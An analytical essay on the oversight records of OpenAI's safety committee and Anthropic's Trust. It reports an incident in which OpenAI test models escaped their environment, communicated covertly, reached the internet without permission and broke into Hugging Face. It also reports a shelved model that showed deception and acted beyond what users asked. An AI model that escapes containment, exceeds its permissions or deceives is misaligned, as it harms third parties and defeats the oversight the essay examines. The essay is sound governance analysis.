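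*Not For Private Gain* notes that some critics say OpenAI broke California's AI safety laws when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Nothing public shows whether the committee considered that objection.

### Why deterrence and deference look alike

A run of approvals, like a run of unanimous votes, could mean either that managers fixed weak models because they feared the committee or that committee members trusted management too much.

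Suppose a company develops 20 models over several years, and four of them have a serious flaw. If the managers expect a strict review, they fix those four before submitting them, but if they expect a lenient review, they submit them as they are. The committee approves all 20 models in both cases, so the approval records are identical, although the public is much safer in the first case.

Even the models' later behaviour may not reveal the difference. If each flaw has a 10% chance of causing visible harm, there is a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that none of the four does. Outsiders would then see 20 approvals and no accidents under either committee.

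Kolter's testimony shows that the committee has not been completely passive, but the lack of pushback from managers is as ambiguous as a run of approvals. Managers may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for delays they had little reason to resist. The clearest evidence of independence would be the committee insisting on a long delay to a profitable model over managers' objections. No such dispute has become public.

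Better records could distinguish between the two explanations. Drafts of a safety case written before the committee's review would show what managers changed because they expected questions. The committee's questions would show how much its members understood. A rule like China's could also require companies to disclose safety committees' objections some months after each release, when the security and commercial reasons for secrecy would be weaker.

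### What OpenAI knew before its models attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. About 700 AI agents took part. The incident is a good test of information flow, because warning signs had appeared inside OpenAI weeks earlier.

The June 27 and July 7 dates below come from Not For Private Gain, and the rest come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

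| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
| July 5 | OpenAI opened a security incident after agents had crashed an internal service |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed the tests |
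| July 11 | Agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack |
| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI led the company to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its models to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role |

About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the day OpenAI understood what its models had done. In its first account of the attack, OpenAI (2026) emphasised that its own security team had found the unusual activity. The team's alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

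Information about the agents' message board stopped well below OpenAI's board of directors. OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen signs of it in May. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) also highlighted these missed signals. Directors who relied on those leaders for information could not have learned about the message board from them.

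This is closer to what happened at General Motors and Blue Bell than to Adams and Ferreira's model, in which the chief executive withholds information. Friendlier directors would not have helped, but a rule sending certain events straight to the committee might have, as long as staff recognised those events.

Such a rule could have applied well before July. One OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while," according to Not For Private Gain. A committee that received a monthly list of cases in which agents exceeded their permissions might have noticed the pattern and asked why OpenAI's system for monitoring its models' reasoning did not cover these tests. OpenAI later concluded that the current version of the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

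OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier signs. The committee's known role begins on July 21, when OpenAI announced that it was regularly briefing its members on new security controls and their effects. Three days later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review. The company also worked with the security firm CrowdStrike. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report.

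These outside investigators helped make up for the committee's lack of staff. But OpenAI arranged their work, whereas the assessor of Facebook's privacy programme reported directly to the directors on its privacy committee. OpenAI's August summary of its findings does not mention the Safety and Security Committee, so it is unclear whether the committee oversaw the review by questioning witnesses, commenting on a draft or just listening to briefings.

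After the attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Staff now have 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who must hear about a concern, who can stop a training run and who can approve restarting it. It did not mention a role for the committee in any of these decisions. The committee may have pressed for the changes, but management had strong reasons of its own to make them after such a public failure.

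### Who held back the Astra models?

In August 2026, while still investigating the attack, OpenAI found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be able to hack well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many research tasks related to Astra and cybersecurity would remain paused until they met a tougher standard.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards, which it now considered good enough. It had restarted its largest training run on August 28. OpenAI presented all of these as company decisions and did not mention the committee.

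That omission matters because the written rules gave little guidance. OpenAI had said it would update the framework before any model reached the critical level, since the existing version did not set out safeguards for such a model. Not For Private Gain objects that the company improvised its safeguards after GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. A safety committee could be most useful when management has to make up rules under commercial pressure. OpenAI launched the model in September. Its safety committee could have halted the release, so it either approved of the model or let it go ahead.

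On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and had shown high levels of deception, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model also went beyond what users had asked it to do without checking with them first.

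The public evidence suggests that management made this decision. Researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Jain, who explained the decision, is an employee, and the Preparedness Framework leaves the initial decision on a release to management. The committee may still have influenced managers, who may have expected it to block the model, especially as Paul Christiano had joined less than three weeks earlier.

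OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful, because California was investigating it and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had already launched three GPT-6 models that month, so it may have lost relatively little by shelving this one. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a release for safety, but we can infer little about the committee from it.

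The committee's role in several policy decisions is also unclear. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California and European law. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level, and it applies mostly to models that OpenAI releases, not those it uses internally. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new framework, so the weaker promises are the ones with legal force. The committee oversees safety practices and should have had a view on the change, but OpenAI has not said whether the members approved it or whether they reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

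### Part-time members without their own staff

Critics' most persistent complaint is that a few part-time directors can't supervise a company of OpenAI's size. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and had recruited several people for its grants and general operations by September. Not For Private Gain found no sign that any of them worked on overseeing the business, and the Foundation still had no chief executive.

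OpenAI's directors have answered this complaint indirectly. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), Kolter told the court that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety. He described separate teams for safeguards, preparedness, alignment and the rules for how models should behave. When lawyers brought up the safety teams OpenAI had disbanded, he replied that other teams were doing some of those teams' research.

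Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated that it did not. He said that the for-profit company "does AI research and ensures safety," while the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization." Not For Private Gain objects that this ignores the nonprofit's duty to oversee safety. The question was about research, though, and a nonprofit can oversee research without doing any. But if Taylor sees safety as the company's job, he may not see why the committee would need its own investigators.

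The 200 employees matter because no committee could test a frontier model without skilled staff, and in Ellul and Yerramilli's study, banks with strong internal risk managers took fewer dangerous risks. But those employees work for the managers whom the committee oversees. Five directors who each gave the committee one day a week would together work the hours of one full-time employee, and they would have to decide which of the 200 employees' findings to question. Even two or three analysts who answered only to the committee could follow up on incidents between meetings.

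Management can also reorganise the staff the committee relies on. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, two months after Kolter had described that team in court. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). *OpenAI Report Card* counts it as the fourth safety team OpenAI has dissolved in about two years. The previous head of safety systems also announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack. Even if OpenAI only moved people between teams, the committee would need to know whether the work it relied on was still being done.

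The committee may have help that the public doesn't know about, because the contract covering the Foundation's staff and resources is secret. Publishing how many people work for the committee would settle much of the argument without exposing technical secrets.

### Christiano's public warnings

Christiano became a director on September 9, 2026, and published a warning the same day. He gave his estimates of the risk and wrote that if companies built superintelligence without much better alignment, they would permanently lose control of it, and "most people could die." Company directors seldom write this way about their own industry.

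The OpenAI Foundation seemed to welcome the criticism. It called Christiano an independent voice on the industry's safeguards and said that people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions made its governance stronger. Taylor said Christiano would strengthen the committee's work. That is hard to reconcile with Taylor's testimony in May, although the Hugging Face attack may have changed his mind since then.

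Public warnings give Christiano some influence even without a majority, as public dissent did for independent directors in China. If he resigned in protest, regulators and employees would pay attention. However, a director risks less by warning about the whole industry than by objecting to one of his own company's models. Christiano wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that he was encouraged by how seriously the other committee members took these issues.

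He also proposed judging AI developers by their "externally verifiable behavior and results." OpenAI has met part of this standard since he joined. It disclosed several more safety incidents in mid-September and set up a process for reporting them, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Christiano may have encouraged this, but the company was also under investigation at the time. The committee's work does not meet his standard yet, because outsiders can't verify what it reviewed or what it asked the company to change.

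### Anthropic's Trust and its safety and risk committee

There is even less public evidence of what Anthropic's oversight bodies have done. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has visibly used only its power to choose directors. There is no public case of it removing a director, opposing a release or making the company change a safety policy. It has no direct power over releases, so the lack of a recorded veto means less than it would for OpenAI's committee. The trustees could still have criticised a decision in public.

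The version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in October 2024 required the company's leaders to share their reports on a powerful model's capabilities with the board and the Trust before releasing it. The board also had to consult the Trust before changing the policy. These rules gave trustees a chance to object beforehand, but management wrote the reports. Richard Fontaine mentioned talking to the Trust's own staff before he became a trustee, but Anthropic has not made clear how many there are or whether any of them can assess a model.

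The Trust's other visible contribution is its commentary in Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report. The commentary records the trustees' opinions but does not oblige management to act on them. Because it appears in a company report, any criticism in it is better evidence of the trustees' independence than praise would be.

Even less is known about the board's safety and risk committee. Anthropic declined to comment when Reuters reported on its governance in an article carried by KSL. The committee has two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, so it presumably acts only when they agree. Narasimhan also runs a drug company, so the complaint about part-time overseers applies at least as strongly here as at OpenAI.

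After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic looked for similar cases. On July 30, 2026, it reported three incidents in which its own models had broken into real systems during tests, all less serious than OpenAI's. Anthropic seems to have recognised them only during this review, so its trustees and directors probably had not heard about them earlier. Not For Private Gain reports that Meta's models also gained access to another organisation's systems. Meta has no board committee for AI safety, so these incidents occurred at companies with very different kinds of oversight.

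In mid-August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI paused some of its work days later. Anthropic may have been right, since its incidents were milder. But a safety committee should examine such a claim before the company makes it, and nothing public shows whether the Trust or the board's committee did. It is also unclear whether either body examined Anthropic's most cautious known decision, to hold back the model that the founders mention in their letter to investors.

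Anthropic will have to disclose slightly more once its stock is listed. American securities rules require listed companies to name any director who attends fewer than 75% of the meetings of the board and the committees they sit on. Investors will therefore learn if Narasimhan or Liddell is often absent, but not what either of them says in meetings. The rule does not cover the trustees.
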